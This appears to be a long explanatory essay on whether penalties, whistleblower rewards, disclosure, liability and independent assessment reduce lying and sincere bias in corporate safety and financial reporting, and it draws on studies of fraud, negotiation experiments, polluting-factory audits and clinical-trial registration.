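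These figures also cannot separate deliberate deception from sincere bias. Almost all the securities fraud cases ended in settlements, partly because insurance for directors and executives does not cover people convicted of fraud. The researchers therefore call the cases alleged fraud and say they cannot establish intent. Some of the misconduct in the 33% may have come from people who believed what they said.

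### What companies lose when they are caught

Karpoff and colleagues examined all 585 companies that US authorities acted against for financial misrepresentation from 1978 to 2002. Only 231 had to pay fines or civil settlements to the authorities. Total legal penalties, including settlements with investors, averaged $23.5 million per company.

The companies lost much more in the stock market, on average 38% of their market value, as news of the misconduct came out. About a quarter of this loss was a correction, as investors learned what the company had really been worth. Expected legal penalties explained another 9% of the loss. Karpoff and colleagues attribute the remaining two-thirds to lost reputation, meaning the business a company loses and the worse terms it gets when customers, suppliers and lenders stop trusting it.

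For each dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar on detection, plus $0.36 in legal penalties and $2.71 in reputation. Putting these losses together with the one-in-three detection rate gives a rough test of whether lying pays:

- With legal penalties alone, detection costs $1.36 per dollar gained. The expected cost is $1.36 ÷ 3, or about $0.45, so lying pays.
- With lost reputation as well, detection costs about $4.08. The expected cost is about $1.36, so lying does not pay.

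When legal penalties and reputational losses are both counted, lying breaks even at a detection rate of about 25%, which is within the confidence interval of the 2023 estimate. With legal penalties alone, the detection rate would have to be about 74%. These figures are only illustrative, because the two studies cover different kinds of misconduct and a manager's personal gains and losses can differ greatly from the company's. They suggest that reputational losses were a stronger deterrent than legal penalties in these cases.

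Reputation may deter lies about danger less than lies about profits. Investors misled about profits lose money themselves, so they are likely to demand better terms next time. If the danger falls mainly on strangers, a company's customers and investors may have less reason to leave. Karpoff and colleagues also studied only companies that the authorities caught, so their results do not show how many others stayed honest for fear of reputational losses.

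### Who brings fraud to light?

In an earlier study, Dyck and colleagues examined 216 cases of alleged fraud at large US companies from 1996 to 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first revealed the alleged fraud, which was not always the person the press called the whistleblower. For Enron, they credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, not Sherron Watkins, the executive who became famous for raising concerns inside the company.

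Employees revealed 17% of the cases, more than auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%). Regulators outside finance, such as those who oversee a particular industry, revealed 13%, as did journalists. Law firms and shareholders each revealed only 3%. The researchers think employees and industry regulators do well because they come across evidence of fraud in their ordinary work, whereas the SEC and lawyers have to look for it.

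Most employees had little to gain by speaking up. Of the 17 who gave their names, 82% said they lost their jobs, quit under pressure or saw their duties change significantly. Many of the 17 told reporters they would not speak up again. Auditors who exposed a client were more likely to lose its business than those who did not.

Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a US law against defrauding the government, people who report fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. These rewards are especially relevant in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees revealed 41% of the healthcare frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Rewards may not explain the whole gap, because healthcare staff may also find fraud easier to spot. The 2002 Sarbanes-Oxley Act offered whistleblowers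 protection from retaliation but no reward, and Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that it led more employees to come forward.

### Do rewards bring out better evidence?

Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos had a better way to isolate the effect of money in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (2021). They examined more than 5,000 False Claims Act lawsuits from 1994 to 2012, a period when three appeals court rulings made whistleblowing more profitable in only some parts of the country. The rulings came at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in lawsuits in the affected courts with changes elsewhere.

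Larger rewards led to 6.9% more lawsuits. The Justice Department spent 36.5% longer investigating the average case, the share of cases it joined rose by 3.2%, and the share that ended in a settlement rose by 3%. These results are evidence against critics' prediction that the extra cases will be weak. Dey and colleagues found no fall in the share of complaints that employees had first raised internally, although critics worry that employees will go straight to the authorities to claim a reward.

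According to the lawsuits, companies ignored most internal complaints, tried to cover up the problem in 10% of cases and opened an investigation in only 6%. More than a third of the employees said the company fired them, and only 21% reported no retaliation. These are one side's claims, and employers that handled complaints properly may never have been sued.

Dey and colleagues used public records to compare whistleblowers with similar people who had worked at the same companies. They estimate that whistleblowers' annual income was up to 8.6% lower, or about $6,500, ten years later. The expected reward was about $140,000, which would cover more than 20 years of such losses. But rewards vary widely, and an employee considering reporting fraud can't know whether the case will succeed.

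Whistleblowers also help after an investigation has begun. Call and colleagues compared SEC and Justice Department cases with and without an employee whistleblower. They identified many of the whistleblowers from complaints of retaliation that employees had filed with a federal labor agency. ASU News' *Whistleblowers help regulators bring stiffer penalties* (2017) reports some of the differences:

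| | No whistleblower | Whistleblower |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties on the company | $8.7 million | $30.5 million |
| Penalties on employees | $22.8 million | $69.4 million |
| Prison sentence | 22.5 months | 41.9 months |

The researchers warn that a few very large cases may distort these figures. They also could not see whether investigators used what each whistleblower told them. Employees may be more likely to speak up about serious frauds, which would bring heavier penalties anyway. In 135 of the 148 instances of whistleblowing, the employee came forward only after an official inquiry had begun. If whistleblowers increased the penalties, most did so by helping to prove fraud the authorities already suspected.

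Rewarding whistleblowers can also deter fraud before anyone has to report it. Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?* describes research by Berger and Lee on the SEC program, which pays people for information about violations of securities law. Among companies that had not previously faced state whistleblower laws, a score that predicts accounting fraud fell by up to 22% after the program began. Another Chicago Booth article on Lee's research puts the reduction from both state laws and the SEC program at about 7%. The score estimates the risk of fraud from a company's accounts, so a lower score does not prove that there was less fraud.

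### The SEC program in 2026

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in successful cases with sanctions of more than $1 million. Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, reports that the SEC made 65 awards worth more than $158 million in the year to September 2026. In the previous year, it made 48 awards worth about $60 million. The 2026 total was below the $225 million reported for 2024 in Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for February 2026* (2026).

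The number of whistleblower tips is a poor guide to how many insiders come forward. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in 2025, the most since its whistleblower program began in 2011, but two people submitted some 12,000 of them, according to Morrison Foerster.

Rewards also depend on the SEC bringing cases. The SEC brought 348 enforcement actions in fiscal 2026 (WilmerHale, *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One*, 2026), 22% fewer than the year before (Law360, *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions*). Civil penalties totaled $343 million (EconoTimes, *SEC Reports $1.095 Billion in Fiscal 2026 Ordered Relief*, 2026), or slightly less than $1 million per action. The SEC's leaders say they don't measure success by case counts or dollar totals. But if potential liars expect fewer cases, they will see a lower chance of punishment, unless the SEC gets better at choosing its targets.

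### What if nobody inside knows the claim is false?

A lie is more likely to be exposed when more people know about it. Suppose 20 employees know that a safety figure is false, and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 64% (1 − 0.95^20). If only three employees know, it falls to 14%. People may wait for someone else to speak first, so a large group can be less likely to expose the lie than this calculation suggests.

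If the whole team sincerely believes the risk figure, there is no lie for whistleblowers to report, discovery to expose or penalties to punish. Such shared belief is more likely at a company where people who worry about the product rarely apply or soon leave. Larger rewards for whistleblowers would not help, because the staff would not know of anything to report.

Complete agreement is probably rare in a large technical workforce, though. On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch in 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets argued that the weather was too cold to launch safely, but their managers overruled them. The engineers could explain the danger without showing that anyone was lying. An employee who disagrees with a 2% risk estimate can likewise report that ten of 100 trials failed and let someone outside the company judge what that means. This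 kind of whistleblowing can help correct sincere bias as well as deception.

The law does not always support someone who reports an honest but overoptimistic safety estimate. The SEC program rewards information about possible violations of securities law, and such an estimate may not violate any. Other laws protect people who report a danger even if they cannot point to a lie, as California's SB 53 does for some employees of AI companies.

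The company may not have to tell the public about the disagreement either. In *Omnicare*, the Supreme Court imagined a company that says it believes a practice is lawful. Six senior lawyers had approved the practice and one junior lawyer had expressed doubts. The Court said that omitting those doubts would not make the company's statement misleading. This is reasonable as a general rule, since any large group will include someone who disagrees, and dissenters are often wrong. But it could also allow a company to omit the doubts of a junior engineer who is right about a danger.

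A dissenter also needs to reach someone able and willing to assess the warning. Harry Markopolos, who worked out that the financier Bernie Madoff was running a fraud, first took his evidence to the SEC in May 2000. Call and colleagues quote his complaint that he reported his concerns five times and nobody listened "until it was far too late".

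## Do penalties correct people who believe what they say?

A penalty for knowingly false claims doesn't apply to an engineer who sincerely reports a 6% risk when the evidence supports 10%. It might still help indirectly if fear of an investigation made the engineer think harder before settling on a figure. According to the argument for matching safeguards to causes, thinking harder won't help much, because people can't correct a bias they don't notice.

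Most experiments on this prediction use rewards instead of punishments. Researchers give people a reason to favor one side, then pay them for accurate judgments and measure how much bias remains. The bonus works like a penalty for being wrong, because people who judge inaccurately lose it even if they were sincere. If people stay biased despite the bonus, a penalty that applies only to liars is unlikely to correct them.

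### Paying agents to be impartial

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010), 112 people negotiated the sale of a company called E-Settle in groups of four. Each group had a buyer, a seller and an agent for each, and all four read the same information. The buyer and seller announced what they thought the company was worth, and their agents either endorsed these figures or suggested changes. The agents also publicly stated the most the buyer should pay and the least the seller should accept.

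Each agent then gave a private valuation that only the experimenter would see. The instructions asked for an impartial answer and offered $3 for coming within $3 million of the value set by eight accounting and finance professors. The professors' figure was $14 million. The average answers, in millions of dollars, were:

| Agents' judgment | Buyers' agents | Sellers' agents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
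| Most the buyer should pay (public) | 12.6 | 20.0 | 7.4 |
| Least the seller should accept (public) | 9.4 | 16.2 | 6.8 |
| What the company is worth (private) | 9.8 | 17.6 | 7.8 |

The gap between the agents' valuations was as wide in private as in public. If the agents had knowingly exaggerated for their clients, their private valuations should have moved closer together once they were rewarded for accuracy. Moore and colleagues conclude that the agents believed their own valuations.

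The agents knew that their role had influenced them but badly underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their private valuations by $0.13 million on average, but those valuations were $4.2 million below the experts'. The agents could also bet on their own accuracy, but those who did were no closer to the experts than those who declined. People who can't tell how far off they are will struggle to correct the error, even when they want to.

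The way agents were paid had no statistically significant effect on their private valuations. Some received a flat $9, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some could receive up to $10 if their client chose to give them future business. There were only about nine agents for each combination of role and pay, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. But even the agents on a flat fee favored their clients, which suggests that working for someone can bias an expert who has no financial stake in the answer.

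In a second experiment with 112 more people, all the agents received a flat fee. The private gap was $5.2 million and the public gap on the most the buyer should pay was $9.2 million, so some of the public slant may have been deliberate this time.

Moore and colleagues also gave 139 professional auditors five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules were unclear. Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. Half of the auditors worked out their own answer before judging the company's, but this did not measurably reduce the bias. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues had proposed a similar change to real audits in 2006, but changing the order of questions on paper is a much weaker measure than making auditors responsible for their own figures.

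These experiments have three limits. Every agent could earn the accuracy payment, so we can't tell whether the bias would have been larger without it. No one risked punishment. Finally, the agents gave their private valuations after taking a public position, and may have wanted to stay consistent with it. Moore and colleagues reply that working professionals would feel more pressure to be consistent, and that people often bring their beliefs into line with what they have said in public. Their reply gives good reason to expect bias in real companies, but it leaves some doubt about whether the agents had fully persuaded themselves.

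### Raising the reward

The $3 reward may have been too small to make people try hard. *Role-Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glöckner, 2012) tested a larger one of €5. In the study, 149 students in Bonn imagined being interns for the prosecution or the defense in a theft case. They read the evidence and spent 20 minutes outlining their side's argument. They then predicted how a real German court had decided the case, and earned the €5 if they were right. Their role was over by then, so they had no reason to favor either side. Of those who had worked for the prosecution, 64% predicted a conviction, compared with 50% of those who had worked for the defense.

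Another 92 students could earn €100 for a correct prediction, but only one in ten of those who were correct would be paid. They took much longer to decide, but the gap between the two sides was 16 percentage points, about the same as before. The gap was only marginally significant in this smaller group. A correct answer was worth €10 on average, up from €5, so the experiment does not show how people would respond to a reward 20 times as large.

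Students on both sides reread much the same evidence but came to give less weight to whatever hurt their own side. This resembles the uneven scrutiny Gilovich described. The result suggests that making an engineer read every failed test would not be enough, because the engineer could still find reasons to discount the failures.

In both experiments, the half of the students who took longest over their predictions showed no significant bias. Careful thought may have corrected their bias, or students who were less biased to begin with may have found the decision harder and so taken longer. Engel and Glöckner did not try to establish which explanation was right.

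### Several remedies for one lawsuit

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues compared other remedies using a single lawsuit, in experiments that Autor (2006) describes in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. A motorcyclist sues a driver for $100,000 after an accident. Two people take the opposing roles and read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real case in Texas. Each then predicts how much a judge awarded, and they have 30 minutes to agree on a settlement. Every $10,000 in the case is worth $1 to the players, and delay costs both of them legal fees. If they can't agree, the judge's award of $30,560 applies.

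The players earned an extra $1 if their prediction was within $5,000 of the award. Plaintiffs' predictions were still almost twice as high as defendants' on average. Engel and Glöckner point out that the bonus was small compared with the $10 at stake in the negotiation. As in the E-Settle experiments, everyone could earn the bonus, so the result shows only that the bias persisted despite a small reward for accuracy.

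*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) varied when negotiators learned which side they were on. Some knew from the start. Others read the case and made their predictions first, then learned their side just before negotiating. The second group settled 94% of the time, compared with 72% for the first, and its predictions showed no self-serving gap. Both groups had the same financial interests during the negotiation, so the difference must have come from whether they knew their side while reading.

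Warning people about the bias did not help. They expected their opponent to be biased but seemed to think they themselves were immune. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) then tested a more specific instruction on 98 business students. Half of them read that disputants often overlook weaknesses in their own case, then had to list the weaknesses in theirs.

| Remedy | Difference between the two sides' predictions | Share of pairs that settled |
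|---|---|---|
| Paying $1 for accuracy | Plaintiffs still predicted almost twice as much | No unpaid group for comparison |
| Learning one's role after reading the case | No self-serving gap | 72% → 94% |
| Warning people about the bias | No effect | No effect |
| Listing the weaknesses of one's own side | $21,783 → $4,676 | 65% → 96% |

The lists reduced the gap by 79%, and the remaining difference could have been chance. They also halved the average legal costs. This is a large effect for an exercise that takes a few minutes. However, the instructions also told plaintiffs that judges often award less than plaintiffs expect, and told defendants the opposite. Some students may have adjusted their predictions to fit that hint. But the earlier warning had failed, which suggests that the hint alone would not have been enough.

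The lesson about timing is harder to apply outside a laboratory, because motorcyclists already know whether they were riding and engineers already know who pays their salaries. Experience may not help much. Babcock and colleagues note that litigants who keep losing can blame unfair judges instead of their own predictions. Stark and Milyavsky report that earlier research found overconfidence and self-serving judgments of fairness among lawyers as well as law students.

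Hippel and Hoeppner repeated the timing experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (2019). Pairs who knew their roles from the start again settled less often, but the effect was much smaller than in the original. A Bayesian analysis, which compares how well competing explanations fit the data, favored the explanation that timing had no effect. They still consider the replication successful, because the result was in the same direction and self-serving readings of the legal arguments accounted for it. The original figures for how much late role assignment helps are therefore probably too high.

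### What kind of scrutiny makes people think harder?

A penalty also makes people expect to have to explain themselves. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on how this expectation affects judgment. Lerner and Tetlock found that people think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, wants accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares more about how people reached their answer than about the answer itself.

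Accountability can strengthen a bias. People who know what their audience wants tend to move toward that view, and those who have already committed themselves to a position tend to look for reasons why they were right. Philip Tetlock told Beck (2017) in an interview that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment.

A fraud investigation meets few of the favorable conditions. It usually starts long after the engineer has settled on a figure, and the engineer can guess what the investigator hopes to find. Managers ask about the figure much sooner, but the engineer usually knows what they want too. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of advertising agency staff, found this problem in a simulated work meeting, where accountability sometimes led people to emphasize what their colleagues or clients would accept over what was most accurate.

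There is some evidence that threats can reduce bias that people barely notice. In 2019, Yuval Feldman and the psychologist Eliran Halali reported two experiments on subtle conflicts of interest. Explicit reminders worked much better than implicit ones, and reminders about punishment worked about as well as reminders about morality. This counts against the strict view that deterrence only affects people who know they are doing wrong. But a reminder just before a short task may have more effect than a law has over a months-long assessment, in which an engineer may make dozens of small choices about what to test and which results to exclude.

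Another once-popular reminder is an honesty statement that people sign at the top of a form instead of the bottom. A widely cited 2012 paper claimed that this made people fill in forms more honestly. In 2020, its five authors and two colleagues reported that they could not reproduce the effect in larger experiments. The following year, researchers who run the blog Data Colada showed that the data from the paper's field experiment, on car mileage reported to an insurer, were fabricated, and the journal retracted the paper. A signature can still help prove who made a knowingly false statement, but there is no good evidence that moving it to the top of a safety report would make the report more honest.

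### Disclosing the stake

Companies often disclose conflicts of interest so that readers can allow for any bias. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this by having people estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers whose interests could differ from theirs. When the conflict of interest was disclosed, the advisers exaggerated more, and the people receiving the advice did not discount it enough. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers felt morally free to exaggerate once they had given a warning, and expected listeners to discount their advice.

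Suppose the engineer would report 6% without disclosure, and readers would accept that figure. If the engineer instead discloses a large shareholding and then reports 3%, readers add 2 points to allow for bias and conclude the risk is 5%. Their estimate is then further from the 10% the evidence supports, although they know more about the engineer's interests.

The field evidence is mixed. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* describes studies of laws that require disclosure of drug companies' payments to doctors. A Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions of several types of drug, both branded and generic. A federal law that took effect in 2012 barely changed the average payment but led companies to pay larger sums to fewer doctors. In states that published the payments, doctors who had accepted less than $100 received less, while those who had accepted more received more. Disclosure can change behavior,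 but these results don't show that it makes doctors' judgments more accurate.

### Liability that ignores state of mind

Laws can also make a company pay for harm whether or not anyone lied. Under negligence rules, the company pays if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. Either rule can work without changing what the company's experts believe, as long as it makes ignoring their possible errors expensive enough that the company buys an outside check.

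Suppose an accident would cost a company $1 billion in damages under strict liability, and an $80 million modification would prevent it. The true risk is 10%, so the expected damages are $100 million and the modification is worth buying. Managers who believe the risk is 6% expect damages of only $60 million, so they refuse to buy it, and strict liability alone does not correct their mistake.

The result can change if the managers have some doubt. Suppose their 6% is an average: they see an 80% chance that the true risk is 5%, and a 20% chance that it is 10%. A reliable outside assessment would tell them which is right. If the answer is 10%, the company can spend $80 million to avoid $100 million in expected damages, and come out $20 million ahead. The assessment is therefore worth:

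20% × $20 million = $4 million

A company that can get the assessment for $2 million should buy it, even though its managers still think the lower risk is more likely. Managers who are certain that the risk is 6% would see no value in the assessment. Such certainty may be common. In Moore and colleagues' second E-Settle experiment, 57% of agents bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, but only 25% were right.

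Compulsory insurance can help even when managers have no doubts. An insurer that thinks the risk is 10% would charge at least $100 million to cover the damages. If it would lower the premium by more than the modification's $80 million cost, the company would save money by making the modification. The insurer has a reason to estimate the risk accurately, as in Ronen's proposal for insurers to hire auditors, but it needs good data and may underprice the policy to win business.

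Negligence rules also encourage outside checks, because a court may decide that a careful company would have paid for an independent assessment. Buying one therefore becomes part of the company's defense. In *Omnicare*, the Supreme Court similarly considered the inquiry behind an opinion as well as its sincerity. But courts judge after the accident, when hindsight bias makes the danger seem more obvious and can make reasonable decisions look careless. A company might respond by buying a review that looks good in court but finds little.

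There is evidence that this kind of liability improves safety. US workers' compensation makes employers pay for injuries at work regardless of fault, and many employers' premiums rise with their injury record. In 1989, the economists Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated that deaths at work would be more than a fifth higher without workers' compensation. In 2022, Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black found that after five US states limited some damages for medical malpractice, patient safety in their hospitals gradually worsened compared with states that had not introduced limits.

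Neither study measured whether managers' beliefs became more accurate or whether employers and hospitals bought more outside checks. Some of the safety gains may have come from people who already knew about a danger and now had a reason to fix it. Both studies also concern injuries that are frequent enough for insurers to price and usually small enough for someone to pay for. In a larger accident, as with fines, a company can't lose more than it is worth. If a company worth $300 million faces a 10% risk of the accident, its expected loss is only $30 million. Without insurance, it would have no financial reason to buy the $80 million modification, even if its managers knew the true risk.

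## Does separating judgment from financial stake reduce bias?

Penalties, bonuses and liability all leave the engineer working for a company that would like a low risk figure. Structural separation changes the engineer's position instead. It comes in several forms, and an institution can adopt one without the others:

| Form of separation | What it would mean for the risk report |
|---|---|
| Independent appointment | A regulator or a lottery picks the assessor, and the company can't dismiss them |
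| Independent payment | The assessor's fee comes from a common fund and does not depend on the answer |
| Blinding | The assessor doesn't know which side is paying |
| Judgment before stake | The assessor evaluates the evidence before learning which answer pays |
| Methods fixed in advance | The assessor chooses the tests, and the rules for discarding data, before seeing any results |

Independent appointment and payment remove the financial stake. The other forms of separation leave it in place but make it harder for the stake to influence the judgment.

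### Auditors whom the factory can't choose

The most thorough test of appointing and paying experts independently took place in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, a court order had required many highly polluting factories there to commission an audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times, measured the pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gas, and reported the readings to the state regulator.

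Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. At the lower price, many auditors probably did not take all the readings they reported.

The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 factories. They randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

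1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

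Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made repeat checks at some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. For airborne particles, those auditors had reported 93% of factories as within the legal limit, but 59% of the repeat checks were above it. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously in a narrow band just below the limit:

| Share of particle readings at 75% to 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Repeat checks |
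|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the factories that had not chosen them, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

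Much of the misreporting looks deliberate. An auditor with a sincere bias might dismiss a high reading as a fluke and measure again, which would lower readings in general but would not put nearly three-quarters of them in a narrow band below the limit. Auditors also reported some very clean factories as only just compliant. This did not help the factories, so the most likely explanation is that the auditors made up the figures to avoid the cost of measuring.

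Separating judgment from financial stake can therefore reduce lying as well as bias. An auditor who gains nothing by pleasing the factory has less reason to invent a reading, and the repeat checks make inventing one riskier. But the trial is weaker evidence that separation corrects sincere bias, because an instrument reading leaves little room for wishful interpretation.

Factories polluted less under the more honest audits. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system than in the comparison group, mainly because their wastewater was cleaner. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for some of this difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14.

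The dirtiest factories cut their pollution most, while the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This fits the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for the worst violations. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of these factories, so they had reason to fear an accurate report. Honest audits might achieve less under a regulator that ignores them.

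Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests this part helped, but the researchers did not randomize its timing. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. If factories could still choose their auditors, auditors with a reputation for leniency would still attract work. Without repeat checks, a factory could secretly pay the assigned auditor for a good report.

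### Experts who know which side hired them

Forensic psychologists have much more room for interpretation than someone measuring smoke. In about 20 US states, courts can confine sex offenders after their sentences end if they seem likely to offend again, and judge that likelihood using psychologists' risk assessments. In real cases, according to Palo Alto University's *What should forensic psychologists know about PCL-R training*, opposing experts agree poorly about the same offender and tend to differ in the direction that suits whoever hired them. This could be because lawyers hire experts who already share their view.

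Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, assigned experts to sides at random, which ruled out the explanation that lawyers choose experts who already favor their side. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess four offenders from the same files, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defense.

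The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* describes how the researchers made the setup convincing. The experts first took two days of training in two standard risk-assessment tools. When they returned a few weeks later, each met an actor playing a lawyer, who made mildly slanted but realistic remarks about the work. The experts received $400, and the "lawyer" hinted that more paid work might follow.

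One of the tools, the PCL-R, is a checklist of psychopathic traits scored from 0 to 40, and assessors have to judge traits such as superficial charm. *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has* (2013) found that experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave scores about three points higher than those who thought they were working for the defense. A score of 30 is the usual threshold for concern, so three points can matter in a borderline case. The other tool, the Static-99R, relies more on facts such as previous convictions, and its scores differed significantly between the two sides in only one of the four cases.

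The largest gap between the average scores of prosecution and defense experts was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defense expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the side made no difference. Many individual experts therefore showed no obvious slant, even though the averages clearly differed.

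The experts seem to have been largely sincere. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that the researchers later sent the experts their scores and asked who was most vulnerable to such bias. Public employees suspected private practitioners, older experts suspected younger ones, and newcomers suspected experienced ones. Someone who had deliberately skewed a score might also blame others, but the effect was smaller on the more factual tool, which fits Kunda's account of how people persuade themselves.

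The experiment does not show whether the fee, the hope of more work or the lawyer's remarks caused the bias. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, largely removed the financial incentive. They asked 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany to assess an allegation of child sexual abuse. Participants imagined that the defense, the alleged victim's lawyers or the court had hired them, and their small reward did not depend on who the imagined client was.

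The three groups' ratings of the allegation's credibility did not differ significantly, but experts working for the defense put more weight on evidence against the allegation than those working for the alleged victim. The court's experts fell in between, but the study was too small to distinguish them from either side. It therefore offers only weak support for having a neutral body appoint experts, though it suggests that working for one side can affect how people select evidence even without a financial stake.

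Half the participants also used a structured method in which they compared each piece of evidence with several competing explanations, but this did not reduce the slant. Participants still chose which evidence to enter and how to rate it.

Blinding would avoid the problem by hiding the client's identity from the expert. In 2010, the legal scholar Christopher Robertson proposed that litigants use an intermediary to choose experts and conceal which side was paying. This is more practical in a lawsuit than in a safety assessment, because an expert reviewing a new aircraft or drug can usually guess that the manufacturer commissioned the review, since nobody else is likely to.

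### Judging before learning the stake

An expert can evaluate the evidence before learning which answer pays more. In 2020, Uri Gneezy, Silvia Saccardo and colleagues reported that financial advisers in an experiment gave less biased advice when they evaluated the investments before learning their own commission. *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?* (Saccardo and Serra-Garcia, 2023) examined this effect in a larger series of online experiments.

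Each adviser recommended one of two products to a client who knew nothing about them. Product A had a 60% chance of paying $2. Product B's chance of paying $2 was equally likely to be 80% or 40%, and the adviser saw the result of one random draw from it. If the draw paid nothing, there was a 75% chance that B was the worse version. B's expected payout was then $1.00, compared with $1.20 for A, so an honest adviser would recommend A. But the adviser might earn a 15-cent commission for recommending B.

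In the first experiment, some advisers learned their commission before seeing the draw and others learned it afterwards. All knew the commission by the time they made a recommendation.

| Share recommending the product that paid a commission | Commission seen first | Draw seen first |
|---|---|---|
| Commission conflicted with the client's interest | 79% | 62% |
| No conflict | 89% | 86% |

Seeing the draw before the commission reduced self-serving advice by 17 percentage points, even though advisers stood to gain just as much from giving it. The result resembles the earlier finding that negotiators are less biased if they learn their role after reading the case. But the draw has to be shown on its own first, because advisers who saw both on the same screen behaved much as if they had seen the commission first.

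Even with this safeguard, 62% of advisers recommended the paid product. Some may have misunderstood the draw, but others probably knew which product was better for the client and still recommended the paid one for the money. Judging first makes it harder for advisers to misread the evidence, but they can still deliberately misreport it.

A 15-cent commission is tiny, but raising all the payments tenfold or a hundredfold in smaller samples did not significantly change the effect of the order. The experiments were also online games lasting a few minutes, whereas an expert who works with a client for years has many more chances to reconsider an inconvenient first impression.

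In further experiments, advisers could choose whether to see the commission or the draw first. When the choice was free, 55% of people who said they worked in finance, insurance or law chose to see the draw first, as did 45% of a general sample. When seeing the commission first cost a third of the commission, 41% still chose it, and when seeing the draw first cost the same amount, 30% chose that.

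Advisers who had acted more selfishly in a separate task were more likely to want to see the commission first. A voluntary scheme would therefore tend to attract the people who need it least, but a compulsory one may work on the people who wouldn't volunteer. Advisers who wanted to see the commission first gave less self-serving advice when the researchers overruled them and showed them the draw first.

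### Fixing the method before the results

Even an engineer who knows the stake may not yet know which methods will produce a low risk figure. In the earlier example of 100 trial runs, the engineer examined the failures more closely than the successes. If, before the trials began, the engineer had written down the rules for discarding a run, and then applied them to every run, the estimate would have stayed near 10%.

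Medical researchers do something similar when they register a clinical trial. Before collecting the results, they state which outcome will decide whether the treatment worked. Otherwise, they could measure many outcomes and emphasize the best. Suppose a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing beneficial by luck on any one outcome. If researchers measure ten unrelated outcomes, there is a 22% chance that at least one will look like a success (1 − 0.975^10).

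Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two (8%) of the 25 published from 2000 onward.

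All the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, were on the public registry before publication. In 12 of the 25 later trials, researchers found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the main one. Kaplan and Irvin point out that researchers might have reported these 12 trials as successes if they had not had to name the main outcome in advance.

This is suggestive, but registration and publication date coincide completely, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the drop. Kaplan and Irvin checked some alternative explanations. About 60% of the trials in each period compared the treatment with a placebo, so tougher comparisons do not explain the change. Companies helped to sponsor 23 of the 25 later trials, but their influence should have made favorable results more common.

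Other explanations are harder to dismiss. Researchers may have already found the most effective heart drugs by 2000. Many earlier trials measured blood pressure or the narrowing of arteries, while most later trials counted heart attacks or deaths, which are harder for a drug to change. Some of the early successes were also clearly real, because five of the earlier trials found a significant reduction in deaths from all causes, an outcome that researchers cannot easily redefine afterwards.

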